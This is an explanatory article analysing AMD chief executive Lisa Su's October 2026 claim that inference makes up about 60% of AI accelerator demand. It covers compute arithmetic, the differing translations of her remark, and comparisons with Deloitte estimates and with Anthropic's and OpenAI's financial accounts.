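# Lisa Su's October 2026 claim that inference is about 60% of AI accelerator demand

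## What are training, inference and agentic workloads?

On 12 October 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, told the Open Compute Project's Global Summit that inference, which means running trained AI models, now makes up about 60% of the AI market. She added that agentic workloads, in which a model works through a task over many steps, have really taken off, according to *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”，AMD预测2030年CPU市场空间翻倍至2000亿美元* (张, 2026), a Chinese report of the speech.

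### Training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it uses to multiply and combine its inputs. A large model has many billions of parameters. The function works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 500 words is a little under 700 tokens.

Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then works backwards through the model from the error to calculate a small correction for each parameter. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*).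 Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates trial answers, called rollouts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Inference means running the trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. The model takes the user's prompt as tokens and outputs one token. That token is added to the input, and the model runs again to produce the next. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs.

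A training run has a budget and an end, and it produces a file of parameters. Inference is the use of that file to answer requests, and each request adds to the cost for as long as the model stays in service. This is why *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes inference as the dominant long-term expense of using a large model. That applies to a single model, but a developer that replaces its model every few months with a larger one keeps paying for training as well. According to a slide AMD showed in July 2026, the computation behind leading training runs has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Whether training or inference is larger across the whole industry depends on whether use grows faster than that.

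### What each costs in operations

Two rules of thumb make the comparison concrete. They apply to a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its N parameters for every token:

- Training costs about 6N operations per token.
- Inference costs about 2N operations per token.

Both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, gives a short derivation. When a token passes forward through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error changes with each parameter and with the inputs to each layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N, for a total of 6N.

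Sardana and colleagues add the two up over a model's life. If D_train is the number of tokens in the training run and D_inf the number of tokens, input and output together, that the model processes for its users, then

total operations ≈ 6N·D_train + 2N·D_inf

Inference uses more compute than the original training run when 2N·D_inf > 6N·D_train. The model size N cancels out, so this happens once the number of tokens served exceeds three times the number trained on (D_inf > 3·D_train).

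Training the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took about 48 billion operations per token, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for 15 trillion tokens. Serving the model takes 16 billion operations per token, so inference matches the training total after 45 trillion tokens. That takes 450 days at 100 billion tokens a day, or 45 days at a trillion a day. Inference's share of one model's lifetime operations is D_inf / (3·D_train + D_inf), where D_inf is the number of tokens served and D_train is the number of training tokens. This share reaches 60% when the model has served 4.5 tokens for every training token.

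Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts parameters this way. The threefold crossover still holds because the same N appears on both sides.

Hardware utilisation matters much more. The rules count operations, but an operator pays for chips, which spend part of their time waiting for data. Sardana and colleagues cite utilisation of 40–60% of a chip's peak speed in training, and as low as about 1% in inference. Utilisation is low when a chip handles few requests at a time, because it must produce output tokens one after another. It can process input tokens together, at close to training efficiency. One of their cost scenarios assumes 50% utilisation for training and 1% for generating output. A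 generated token then ties up as much chip capacity as 200N operations at full speed, and a training token only 12N. Measured in chip time, inference would overtake training once the number of output tokens reached 6% of the number of training tokens. Inference's share of chips can therefore be much larger than its share of operations. This scenario is extreme, since operators can raise utilisation by batching many requests together, and inference can also run at lower numerical precision, which makes each operation cheaper.

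Counting other omitted work would push the crossover later. D_train covers only one successful run, and leaves out the failed runs, small trial runs and reinforcement learning that a developer has to pay for before it has a model worth serving. If these doubled the training operations, the model would reach the crossover after serving six tokens, rather than three, for each token of the final run.

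The rules also leave out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to those before it. This simplification is fair for short texts but less so for long ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a fuller formula, in which attention adds another 2N per token once the text's length in tokens reaches about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token). For a model with a width of 8,192, that is about 98,000 tokens, a length that agents working on long tasks can reach.

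### One agentic request from start to finish

In an ordinary chatbot exchange, a person sends a question and the model returns an answer. An agentic workload is a task in which a model takes many steps with little human input, calling tools and often other models. Tools are programs the model can run, such as a web search, a database query or a code compiler.

*SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling such work across GPU clusters, describes the usual loop. The model generates a "thought" and an "action". If the action is "finish", the task ends. Otherwise, the surrounding software runs the tool named in the action and adds the result, called the "observation", to the text so far. The model then runs again on the longer text. The diagram of this loop that AMD presented in July also includes sub-agents, which are additional model runs with their own instructions. The main run delegates part of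 the work to them.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix the fault. The table follows that request and shows which chips do each part of the work, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Software receives the request, checks permissions, retrieves relevant files and assembles the prompt | CPU |
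| Planning | The model generates a plan: reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, change it, test it | Accelerator |
| Model call | The model generates a command to search the payment code | Accelerator |
| Tool use | The search runs, and software adds its result to the prompt for the next model call | CPU |
| Sub-agent | A second model run goes through the error logs while the first continues with the code | Accelerator for its model calls, CPU for its tools |
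| Checking | The shop's tests run on the changed code; the model processes the outcome and generates either another attempt or "finish" | CPU for the tests, accelerator for the model |
| Result | Software validates the answer and delivers it | CPU |

The middle rows may repeat dozens of times, and the text grows at each turn. If the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and every turn adds 2,000, the inputs to twenty model calls total 580,000 tokens. Serving systems avoid most of this work by keeping intermediate results in memory, so the model needs to process each token only once. Even then, it processes 48,000 tokens by the twentieth call, nearly five times the original prompt.

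Tool calls vary widely in how long they take. In the production traces that *SAGA* cites, half of all code executions finished within 180 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took 28 seconds or more. For calls to websites and other online services, the corresponding figures were 850 milliseconds and 45 seconds. The accelerator does no work for a request while it waits on a tool, but it can serve other requests. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that CPU processing took up to 88% of the time between request and result in tasks where tools dominate. The share would be quite different in tasks that consist mainly of reasoning.

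Not every tool runs best on a CPU. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) profiled 19 tools and found that 11 ran better on a GPU and only one on a CPU; the other seven were ambiguous or showed no real difference. All 19 were AI tools, so the result is weak evidence about compilers, databases and test suites, which make up much of what a coding agent calls.

### The hardware and the companies

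An accelerator is a chip designed for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a custom AI chip. It performs many multiplications and additions at the same time, which suits AI models because a forward pass consists almost entirely of these operations. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. It handles long chains of varied instructions, where each step often depends on the previous result. It runs operating systems, databases and most of an agent's tools.

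Large models need many accelerators working together, and suppliers now sell them by the rack. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of accelerators, CPUs and network parts that a supplier designs and sells as one machine. AMD's first is Helios, whose fast internal networking lets the whole rack function as a single computer (ServeTheHome, 2026). Helios holds 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs, according to AMD's launch announcement (2026), and competes with Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

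AMD trails Nvidia in accelerators. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) describes AMD as trying to take market share from Nvidia in data centre chips. AMD is much stronger in server CPUs, where its main rival is Intel and it puts its own share of revenue at 46%. Agents need a lot of both kinds of chip, so a shift towards them would benefit AMD, which is one reason to look for outside evidence before accepting its figures.

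The Open Compute Project (OCP), whose summit Su addressed, is an industry body through which companies share designs and agree on open standards for data centre hardware, so that equipment from different suppliers fits together. For example, AMD built Helios for Open Rack Wide, a rack format from Meta (Tom's Hardware, *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025*, 2025). AMD also has a seat on the OCP's board, which went to Robert Hormuth, one of its vice presidents (Converge Digest, 2025). Su was speaking to both customers and competitors, as the other companies that presented at the 2026 summit included Meta, Arm, Broadcom and Nvidia (Vincent, *OCP 2026*, 2026).

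Speeches like this rely heavily on the total addressable market (TAM), a company's estimate of all yearly sales, by every supplier, in a market where it could compete. *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference* (Jander, 2026) reports that in July Su put the TAM for AI computing at $2 trillion by 2030, including about $1.4 trillion for accelerators and $200 billion for server CPUs. By October her figure for accelerators was close to $1.5 trillion. Because the TAM includes sales by Nvidia and other suppliers, the market could grow to the size Su expects while AMD's share stays small.

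## What did Lisa Su say, and what is 60 percent a share of?

### The October wording

Su spoke in San Jose on the day AMD introduced Helion, a rack of CPUs for agents (Schroth, 2026, *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores*). The detailed accounts of her remarks on inference are in Chinese, and none quotes her original English. They differ on whether inference has already reached 60% or will reach it later.

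张 quotes Su, in translation, as saying "we think inference now accounts for about 60% of the market", in a sentence that opens with "this year". But 张 introduces the quotation by writing that Su expects inference to take about 60% "in the future", so the article supports reading the figure as either current or a forecast.

The financial news agency Cailian turned the sentence into a forecast. Its report in 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026) says Su judged that inference "will in future account for 60% of the overall market". 东方财富网's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年” CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026) carried the same report, so the two pages contain a single translation. A report from the financial site Gelonghui, carried in 金融界's *年内暴涨182%！AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年* (2026), says Su "expects" inference to take about 60% of the AI market, but does not present this as a direct quotation. The three accounts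 agree on the rest of the passage, in which Su called 2026 the year of inference and then discussed agentic workloads.

Grammar may explain part of the disagreement. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator who wants to show when something happens has to add a word such as "now" (现在) or "in future" (未来). If Su said something like "inference will be about 60% of the market this year", a translator working quickly could have chosen either word. This wording is a guess, but she had used "will be" in the same way three months earlier.

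### The July figure and its missing source

Su's remarks on 23 July, at AMD's Advancing AI event in San Francisco, are much better documented. According to the transcript *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), she told the audience that 2026 was the first year in which the world was using more AI compute to run models than to train them. AMD estimated that in 2026 "roughly 60% of the global AI compute capacity will be used for inference". The transcript contains slips elsewhere (it lists 75 GPUs in a Helios rack instead of 72), but Jander and Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026) both quote the sentence in almost the same words.

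In July, the 60% was AMD's estimate of inference's share of global computing capacity in 2026. Fortune (2026) kept this meaning and called the figure a projection. Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a commentary from an analyst firm, instead describes roughly 60% of global capacity as "now serving inference", which turns an estimate for the full year into a fact about July. English-language writers were therefore changing the tense of the claim well before anyone translated it into Chinese.

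A slide behind Su had the heading "But Inference is Now the AI Workload". It shows the "training vs inference split" going from 60%/40% to 50%/50% to 40%/60%, but does not specify what these are percentages of. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, reads the three splits as figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026, which fits Su's statement about 2026. He calls them shares of the AI accelerator market, whereas Su had spoken of compute capacity. Morgan seems to treat the two as interchangeable, since he writes of "compute (and therefore revenues)", but they are interchangeable only if a unit of compute costs the same for training and inference.

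The published versions compare as follows.

| Version | When inference is at 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|
| July speech, in *Advancing AI 2026* | 2026 | Global AI compute capacity |
| July slide, as Morgan reads it | 2026 | AI accelerator market |
| October speech, quotation in 张 | Now | "The market" |
| October speech, quotation in 凤凰网 | In future | "The overall market" |
| October speech, paraphrase in 金融界 | No date | AI market |

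AMD gives no source for the split. The July slides end with several pages of detailed endnotes, but none covers the division between training and inference. The endnotes do cite Mercury Research estimates for AMD's 46% share of server CPU revenue in the first quarter of 2026, for example, and list memory sizes and software versions for benchmark tests. Su named no source when she gave the figure, and the company's event page, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), links to the slides without adding one. The legal notice at the front of the slides classes statements about AI demand as forward-looking and based on AMD's "current beliefs, assumptions and expectations", which seems to be a fair description of the 60% as well.

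The numbers look like rounded estimates because they move in steps of exactly ten points. If 60% is rounded to the nearest ten, the actual share could be anything from 55% to 65%. At the lower end, inference would account for only slightly more demand than training.

AMD could not easily measure the split. The same accelerator can train a model and serve one on the same day, and Su presented Helios as built for both. Sales records show who bought a chip, but not how the buyer uses it. AMD most likely bases the figure on what customers tell it. Su said in July that AMD revises its market forecasts every few months "based on what our customers are saying", though she was talking about the size of the market, not the split. Those customers include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic, which together run a large part of the world's accelerators and know how they use them. Their accounts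 would be good evidence, but AMD has not published them or explained how it got from a few large buyers to a worldwide figure.

### Has inference reached 60%, or will it?

AMD's older forecasts can help test the Cailian version, in which the 60% share is still in the future. On 12 June 2025, at the previous Advancing AI event, Su repeated an earlier forecast that the market for data centre accelerators would grow by more than 60% a year, to $500 billion in 2028, and said it now looked likely to exceed that. She also said that inference would grow "more than 80% a year for the next few years", according to a transcript from AMD (2025). The market forecast started from a base of $45 billion in 2023, according to Converge Digest's report on a later speech by AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster.

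If inference grows faster than the market that contains it, its share has to rise. Suppose inference was at 50% in 2025, as the July 2026 slide has it. Then its share n years later is

share = 50% × (1.8 / 1.6)ⁿ = 50% × 1.125ⁿ

The table sets the whole market in 2025 at 100.

| Year | Market | Inference | Training | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2026 | 160 | 90 | 70 | 56% |
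| 2027 | 256 | 162 | 94 | 63% |
| 2028 | 410 | 292 | 118 | 71% |

On this path, inference passes 60% between 2026 and 2027 and keeps rising. If Su meant in October that inference would settle at 60%, she was forecasting a smaller role for inference than AMD forecast in June 2025. That would be odd in a speech about how quickly the use of agents had grown.

However, the calculation is sensitive to the growth rates. Both are minimums ("more than"), and Su said the market forecast was probably too low. If the market grew by 70% a year and inference by 80%, the share would be 53% in 2026, 56% in 2027 and 59% in 2028, so "60% in future" would be a reasonable summary. If the market grew by 60% and inference by 90%, the share would already be 59% in 2026. The rates cannot continue for long in any case, because with inference growing by 80% and the market by 60%, inference would be larger than the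 whole market by 2031.

The two rates also may not describe the same thing. The 60% rate is for yearly sales in dollars. Su gave the 80% rate immediately afterwards, and Fierce Sensors reported it as driving AMD's addressable market, but she ended the sentence by calling inference the largest driver of "AI compute". The shares in the table assume that she meant dollars both times.

The July 2026 slide gives a second check that does not depend on a growth rate for the market. The ratio of inference to training was 0.67 in 2024, 1 in 2025 and 1.5 in 2026, so it grew by half each year. At that pace, it would reach 2.25 in 2027 and about 3.4 in 2028, which correspond to inference shares of 69% and 77%. Three rounded data points, one of them partly a forecast, are a weak basis for a trend. Still, inference would stay at 60% only if the ratio stopped rising immediately, and Su argued in July that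 agentic AI was "accelerating the shift even faster".

Morgan recalls industry projections from before the generative AI boom that inference would eventually need three or four times as much compute as training, or 75–80% of the two combined. He takes AMD's 60% as a sign that the shift to inference is under way but incomplete.

The version in which inference is at about 60% *now* is therefore more likely. It matches the July statement in number and year, and in both speeches Su went straight on to agents. "In future" could also have meant next year, which would put her figure close to the 63% that AMD's June 2025 path gives for 2027. But she would then have been lowering the 2026 estimate she gave in July, and none of the October reports mentions a revision.

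### Four totals, four shares

The change from "compute capacity" in July to "the market" in October is harder to resolve than the tense. At least four quantities could lie behind those words:

- **Operations:** the additions and multiplications that the world's accelerators carry out in a year.
- **Accelerator-hours:** the number of hours for which accelerators are busy, however much or little they get done in that time.
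- **Installed capacity:** the combined peak speed of all the accelerators in place, divided according to the job each one has.
- **Yearly chip spending:** what buyers pay for new accelerators in a year, divided according to the job each one is for.

An imaginary world with 3,000 accelerators shows how far these can diverge. In that world, 2,000 accelerators are old and have a peak speed of 1 unit each. The other 1,000 are new this year, cost $40,000 each and have a peak speed of 4 units each. Developers train models on 600 of the new chips. The other 400 new chips and all the old ones run inference.

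The training chips are busy 90% of the time and reach 40% of their peak speed when busy. The inference chips are busy 60% of the time, because fewer people send requests at night. When busy, they reach only 10% of their peak speed, because they spend much of that time waiting for data. These figures are invented, but they are within the range that Sardana and colleagues cite for real systems.

| Total | Training | Inference | Inference share |
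|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (average speed achieved) | 864 units | 216 units | 20% |
| Chip spending this year | $24 million | $16 million | 40% |
| Installed capacity | 2,400 units | 3,600 units | 60% |
| Accelerator-hours in a year | 4.7 million | 12.6 million | 73% |

The operations row comes from multiplying capacity by time in use and by the speed achieved, which gives 2,400 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 864 for training and 3,600 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 216 for inference. All four rows describe the same chips doing the same work in the same year. Depending on the row used, someone could truthfully report that inference is a fifth of AI computing in this example or nearly three quarters. Outside estimates can therefore differ from AMD's without contradicting it.

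The chip spending row matters most to a company that sells chips, and inference's share of spending can change while its share of capacity stays the same. Suppose the owners instead put 700 of the new chips into inference and shifted 1,200 old ones to training. Training would still have 2,400 units of capacity (300 × 4 + 1,200) and inference 3,600 (700 × 4 + 800). Inference's share of installed capacity would stay at 60%, but its share of the year's spending would rise from 40% to 70%. So even if Su's July figure is exactly right, we can't tell from it how much of this year's accelerator spending is for inference.

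"Capacity" is also ambiguous because an accelerator's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. AMD rates a Helios rack at 2.9 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) with 4-bit numbers and 1.4 exaflops with 8-bit numbers. Operators can often run inference at the lower precision, while training usually needs more. AMD does not explain how it counts. If an analyst counted inference racks at their 4-bit speed and training racks at their 8-bit speed, an even split of racks would count as 67% inference, and a 60% share would require only 42 of every 100 racks to run inference.

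Su's July wording comes closest to installed capacity, because she spoke of capacity and what the world uses it for. She may have meant accelerator-hours, since capacity "used for inference" could mean capacity that is busy with it. She is unlikely to have meant operations, because AMD would need to know how efficiently other companies run their chips to count those.

If the translations are accurate, Su's October wording suggests that the 60% is a share of spending. AMD normally uses "market" to mean total yearly sales, and Su gave her forecasts for accelerators and CPUs in the same speech. She may also have had a dollar figure to draw on. One of the July slides charts accelerator sales for each year from 2025 to 2030, split into training and inference, although it prints values only for the totals. Morgan notes that a reader could derive a revenue ratio from AMD's charts. Inference may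 therefore be about 60% of both capacity and spending in AMD's model, or Su may have used "market" loosely for the figure she gave in July.

A rough check makes the 60% figure look a little doubtful as a share of spending. If inference rises from 50% to 60% of spending, training falls from 50% to 40%. If total spending is multiplied by g over the same period, inference spending is multiplied by 1.2g and training spending by 0.8g. AMD expects accelerator sales to grow by more than 45% a year on average until 2030. At 45% growth in 2026, inference spending would rise by 74% and training spending by only 16%. Yet AMD says the compute behind leading training runs grows fivefold every year. These figures don't outright contradict each other, because newer chips do more per dollar, developers can run them for longer, and leading runs are only one part of training. Sales may also grow much faster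 in 2026 than the average. If they doubled, training spending would rise by 60%.

"The AI market" in Su's 60% figure has to mean computing or the chips that do it. If she had meant sales of AI services, inference would be close to 100%, because customers pay almost entirely for a model's output.

### Where inference ends and training begins

Whatever the total, the share also depends on what counts as training and what counts as inference. Most work is easy to classify, since pre-training changes a model's parameters and answering a customer's question does not. But developers also run their models for their own purposes, and that work can be harder to classify.

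Reinforcement learning is the largest difficulty in separating inference from training. When a model generates rollouts, its trial answers, it is doing inference in every technical respect. It produces tokens one at a time with fixed parameters, and it uses the hardware in the same way as when it serves a customer. The parameters change only after a program or another model has scored the rollouts. But the whole cycle exists to train the model, so a developer would naturally charge all of it to the training budget.

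Synthetic data and evaluations raise the same question. Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. Evaluations are tests, often many thousands of them, that a developer runs on a model to find out what it can do before release.

| Work | Does it change parameters? | Does it serve a customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | No |
| Parameter updates in reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
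| Generating rollouts | No | No |
| Generating synthetic data | No | No |
| Evaluations | No | No |
| Agents that a developer's own researchers use | No | No |
| Answering customers' requests | No | Yes |

In a count by operation, every row with a "no" in the middle column is inference. In a count by purpose, every row with a "no" in the last column is training, or at least development. The four rows with "no" in both columns therefore switch from inference to training or development when the count is by purpose.

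Counting rollouts as inference could raise Su's figure considerably. Suppose AMD counts by purpose, so the 40% for training includes rollouts. If rollouts make up half of that 40%, running models accounts for 80% of the total (60 + 20). If they make up a quarter, the figure is 70%.

Rules of thumb for operations give some idea of how plausible a half is. For a model with N active parameters, generating a token of a rollout takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so generation is a quarter of the operations in the cycle. Its share of chip time is much larger. At the imaginary world's utilisation of 10% for generating and 40% for training, each token takes as much chip time as 20N operations at full speed to generate and 15N to train on, so generation uses 57% of the chip time. If the developer discards half of the rollouts as uninformative, generation's share rises to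 73%, because the model has to generate two tokens for each one it trains on. These figures leave out scoring, which adds more inference when the scorer is itself a model.

Pre-training involves no rollouts, though, and it is still a large part of the total. If rollouts take up 57% of reinforcement learning time, reinforcement learning would have to take up seven eighths of training time for rollouts to reach half. If it takes up half, rollouts are about 29% of training time, and running models accounts for 71% of the total. An 80% share is possible, particularly once synthetic data and evaluations are added, but only for a developer that does far more reinforcement learning than pre-training.

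The adjustment goes the other way if AMD already counts by operation. Some of the 60% is then work that developers do for themselves, such as rollouts, synthetic data and tests. If that work is a sixth of the inference share, customers account for half of all AI compute, and if it is a quarter, they account for 45%. This would weaken Su's explanation in July that billions of people now use AI every day, because demand from developers' own work depends on their research budgets rather than on how much customers use AI and what they will pay for it.

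Phrases in Su's July speech fit both ways of counting. She contrasted compute used "to run models" with compute used to train them, which suggests a count by operation. A few sentences later she described a shift from "building models to putting them to work", which would count rollouts as part of building models. The slides contain no definition.

The choice also affects Su's claim that 2026 is the first year in which inference has overtaken training. AMD's slide shows the two level in 2025. If the slide counts by purpose, reclassifying even a small amount of rollout generation as inference would put inference ahead that year. The slide puts training at 60% in 2024, so the same change would bring the two level that year if a sixth of training compute went on generating rollouts and synthetic data. Counted by operation, inference may well have overtaken training a year or two before 2026.

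## Do other estimates and company accounts agree?

The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference slightly higher than AMD does, at roughly two-thirds of the world's AI compute in 2026. However, Anthropic appears to have spent more in 2025 on compute for research and training than on serving its users, and OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that it did too. The largest AI developers use less than half of the world's accelerators, so these findings are compatible, but only if other users devote a large majority of theirs to inference.

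### Estimates for the whole market

In its technology predictions for 2026, written in late 2025, Deloitte put inference at a third of compute in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026.

Deloitte's estimates nearly match AMD's through 2025. AMD puts inference's share at 40% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026. Deloitte's ratio of inference to training rises from 0.5 in 2023 to 1 in 2025, which is a share of 50%. If the ratio grew at a constant rate, it was about 0.71 in 2024, a share of 41%. For 2026, Deloitte expects twice as much inference as training, a share of about 67% compared with AMD's 60%. The difference is minor because both round their figures coarsely.

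The match with Deloitte's figures is not strong support for AMD, because Deloitte didn't measure the shares. Its only footnote for them cites an article that Rodrigo Liang wrote for the World Economic Forum in January 2025, when any figure for 2025 or 2026 could only be a forecast. Liang also co-founded SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the designers of inference chips, so he had much the same interest in the answer as Su. If AMD also drew on forecasts already circulating in the industry, the two series are not independent evidence.

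Deloitte sells advice on AI to companies, and it concludes that the world probably needs all the data centres now planned. Its total is also a little unclear, because Deloitte starts from generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) and then gives a share of "all compute". If "all compute" leaves out older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts for a social media feed, Deloitte's total is narrower than Su's global AI compute capacity.

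Deloitte also forecasts sales by type of chip, which is different from the split between training and inference. It expects sales of chips optimised for inference to pass $50 billion in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for expensive general-purpose AI chips, which can both train and run models. Inference chips would be about a fifth of spending, even though inference takes two-thirds of compute, so most inference must run on general-purpose chips. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing on either type, about 58% of the general-purpose chips would be running inference.

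Nvidia sells far more accelerators than AMD, so its own split between training and inference is a useful comparison. On an earnings call in February 2024, its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that inference had made up about 40% of data centre revenue over the past year. That period is close to calendar 2023, for which Deloitte puts inference at a third of compute, but Kress's figure is a share of one supplier's revenue. It suggests that inference was already a large part of the business before the rise of agents. However, it is much too old to test a claim about 2026, and Nvidia has the same interest in the answer as AMD.

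### Anthropic's accounts

The newest company figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. In the first half of the year, it recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, gives nine-month totals of $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure and $33.2 billion for revenue.

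The expense covers more than serving customers, so it does not give a split by itself. But revenue narrows the range. Let m be the margin on serving, which is the part of each dollar of revenue that remains after Anthropic has paid for the inference behind it. If serving costs consist entirely of compute, then

inference share = (1 − m) × revenue / compute expense = (1 − m) × 1.77

| Margin on serving | Cost of serving, January–September 2026 | Inference share of compute expense |
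|---|---|---|
| 50% | $16.6 billion | 88% |
| 60% | $13.3 billion | 71% |
| 66% | $11.3 billion | 60% |
| 75% | $8.3 billion | 44% |
| 85% | $5.0 billion | 27% |

Inference would make up 60% of Anthropic's compute expense, matching Su's figure, if the company's margin were 66%. A higher margin would mean a lower inference share, because each dollar of revenue would take less compute to serve. The margin in 2025 was about 40%, according to press reports. At that margin, serving would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the whole compute expense, so on these assumptions the margin must have risen to at least 43%.

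Anthropic's margin may have risen a great deal, to 85% according to the title of Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin on all serving, only about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to inference. But companies use "margin" for several measures, some of which leave out the cost of serving free users, so the 27% is best read as the low end of a wide range.

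Spending can also be a poor guide to capacity. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term compute. That was about half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense, and Anthropic described this capacity as higher-cost, according to Sacra. Inference had a larger share of the quarter's spending than of its computing power if Anthropic rented this capacity mainly to keep up with customer demand, and a smaller share if the capacity was mainly for research.

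Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes inference 40% of the combined amount. The research and training figure comes from The Information, and Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. Both are based on projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

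Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 looks about right when compared with the listing documents. They give $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the average of about $1.5 billion in the earlier quarters and the $3.4 billion that the 2026 figures imply for the first quarter of 2026. This comparison checks only the total, not inference's share. If the true margin in 2025 was 30%, inference cost $3.15 billion and its share was 43%.

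### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron (2026) published figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites the Financial Times for the same totals of $34 billion in spending and $13 billion in revenue. Zitron is a critic of the AI industry's finances and sells a newsletter on the subject, but his figures come from the audited accounts, not his own estimates.

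OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of its payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, under research and development. It booked another $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, which covers the cost of providing a product to customers. If the first amount is research and training compute, as Zitron believes, and the second is inference, then inference was 36% of the combined amount. OpenAI also booked $527 million of Microsoft charges under sales and marketing. Even if all of that paid for serving free ChatGPT users, inference's share would rise only to 38%.

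These payments total $17.2 billion and seem to cover most of OpenAI's compute for the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which implies a little under $17 billion for 2025. But the payments may include things other than compute. If the $6.05 billion includes part of the revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft, the true figure for inference is lower.

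Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives a different split for OpenAI, whose 2025 compute went "roughly evenly" to inference and to research and development, according to reported figures. An Epoch AI article on whether AI companies can make a profit puts OpenAI's inference spending at $4 billion between August and December 2025, when revenue was $6 billion, and assumes that inference spending stayed proportional to revenue through the year. On that assumption, the full year's revenue of $13.07 billion implies about $8.7 billion of inference spending, or 54% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute.

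The audited accounts are hard to reconcile with $8.7 billion, because OpenAI's whole cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, and that normally includes more than compute. Both splits describe the same company in the same year, so a difference in totals does not explain the gap. Bookkeeping might explain it, for example if OpenAI ran models for product tests and charged this to research. About $2.3 billion of the research charge would have to be inference to bring the Microsoft payments to an even split. Without evidence of that, the accounts deserve more weight than the press reports, and 36–40% is the better estimate for 2025.

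Neither split includes all the inference done with OpenAI's models, because Microsoft also runs them for its own products, such as Copilot, and for Azure cloud customers. OpenAI's disclosures of its data centre capacity probably leave this out, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including it would increase OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute, of which 36 are inference, and Microsoft uses another 25 to run OpenAI's models. Inference is then 61 of 125 units, or 49%. If OpenAI's own compute is instead split evenly, inference is 75 of 125 units, or 60%. Whether OpenAI's models had already reached AMD's figure in 2025 therefore depends on which split is correct and whether Microsoft's use is counted.

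Inference made up a smaller share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on research and training compute and $1.8 billion, or 26% of the total, on inference. The figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years, so it doubled a reported $1 billion. Without that adjustment, the inference share is 31%. With either figure, the share rose between 2024 and 2025, as it does in AMD's series, but from a lower starting point.

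### The estimates side by side

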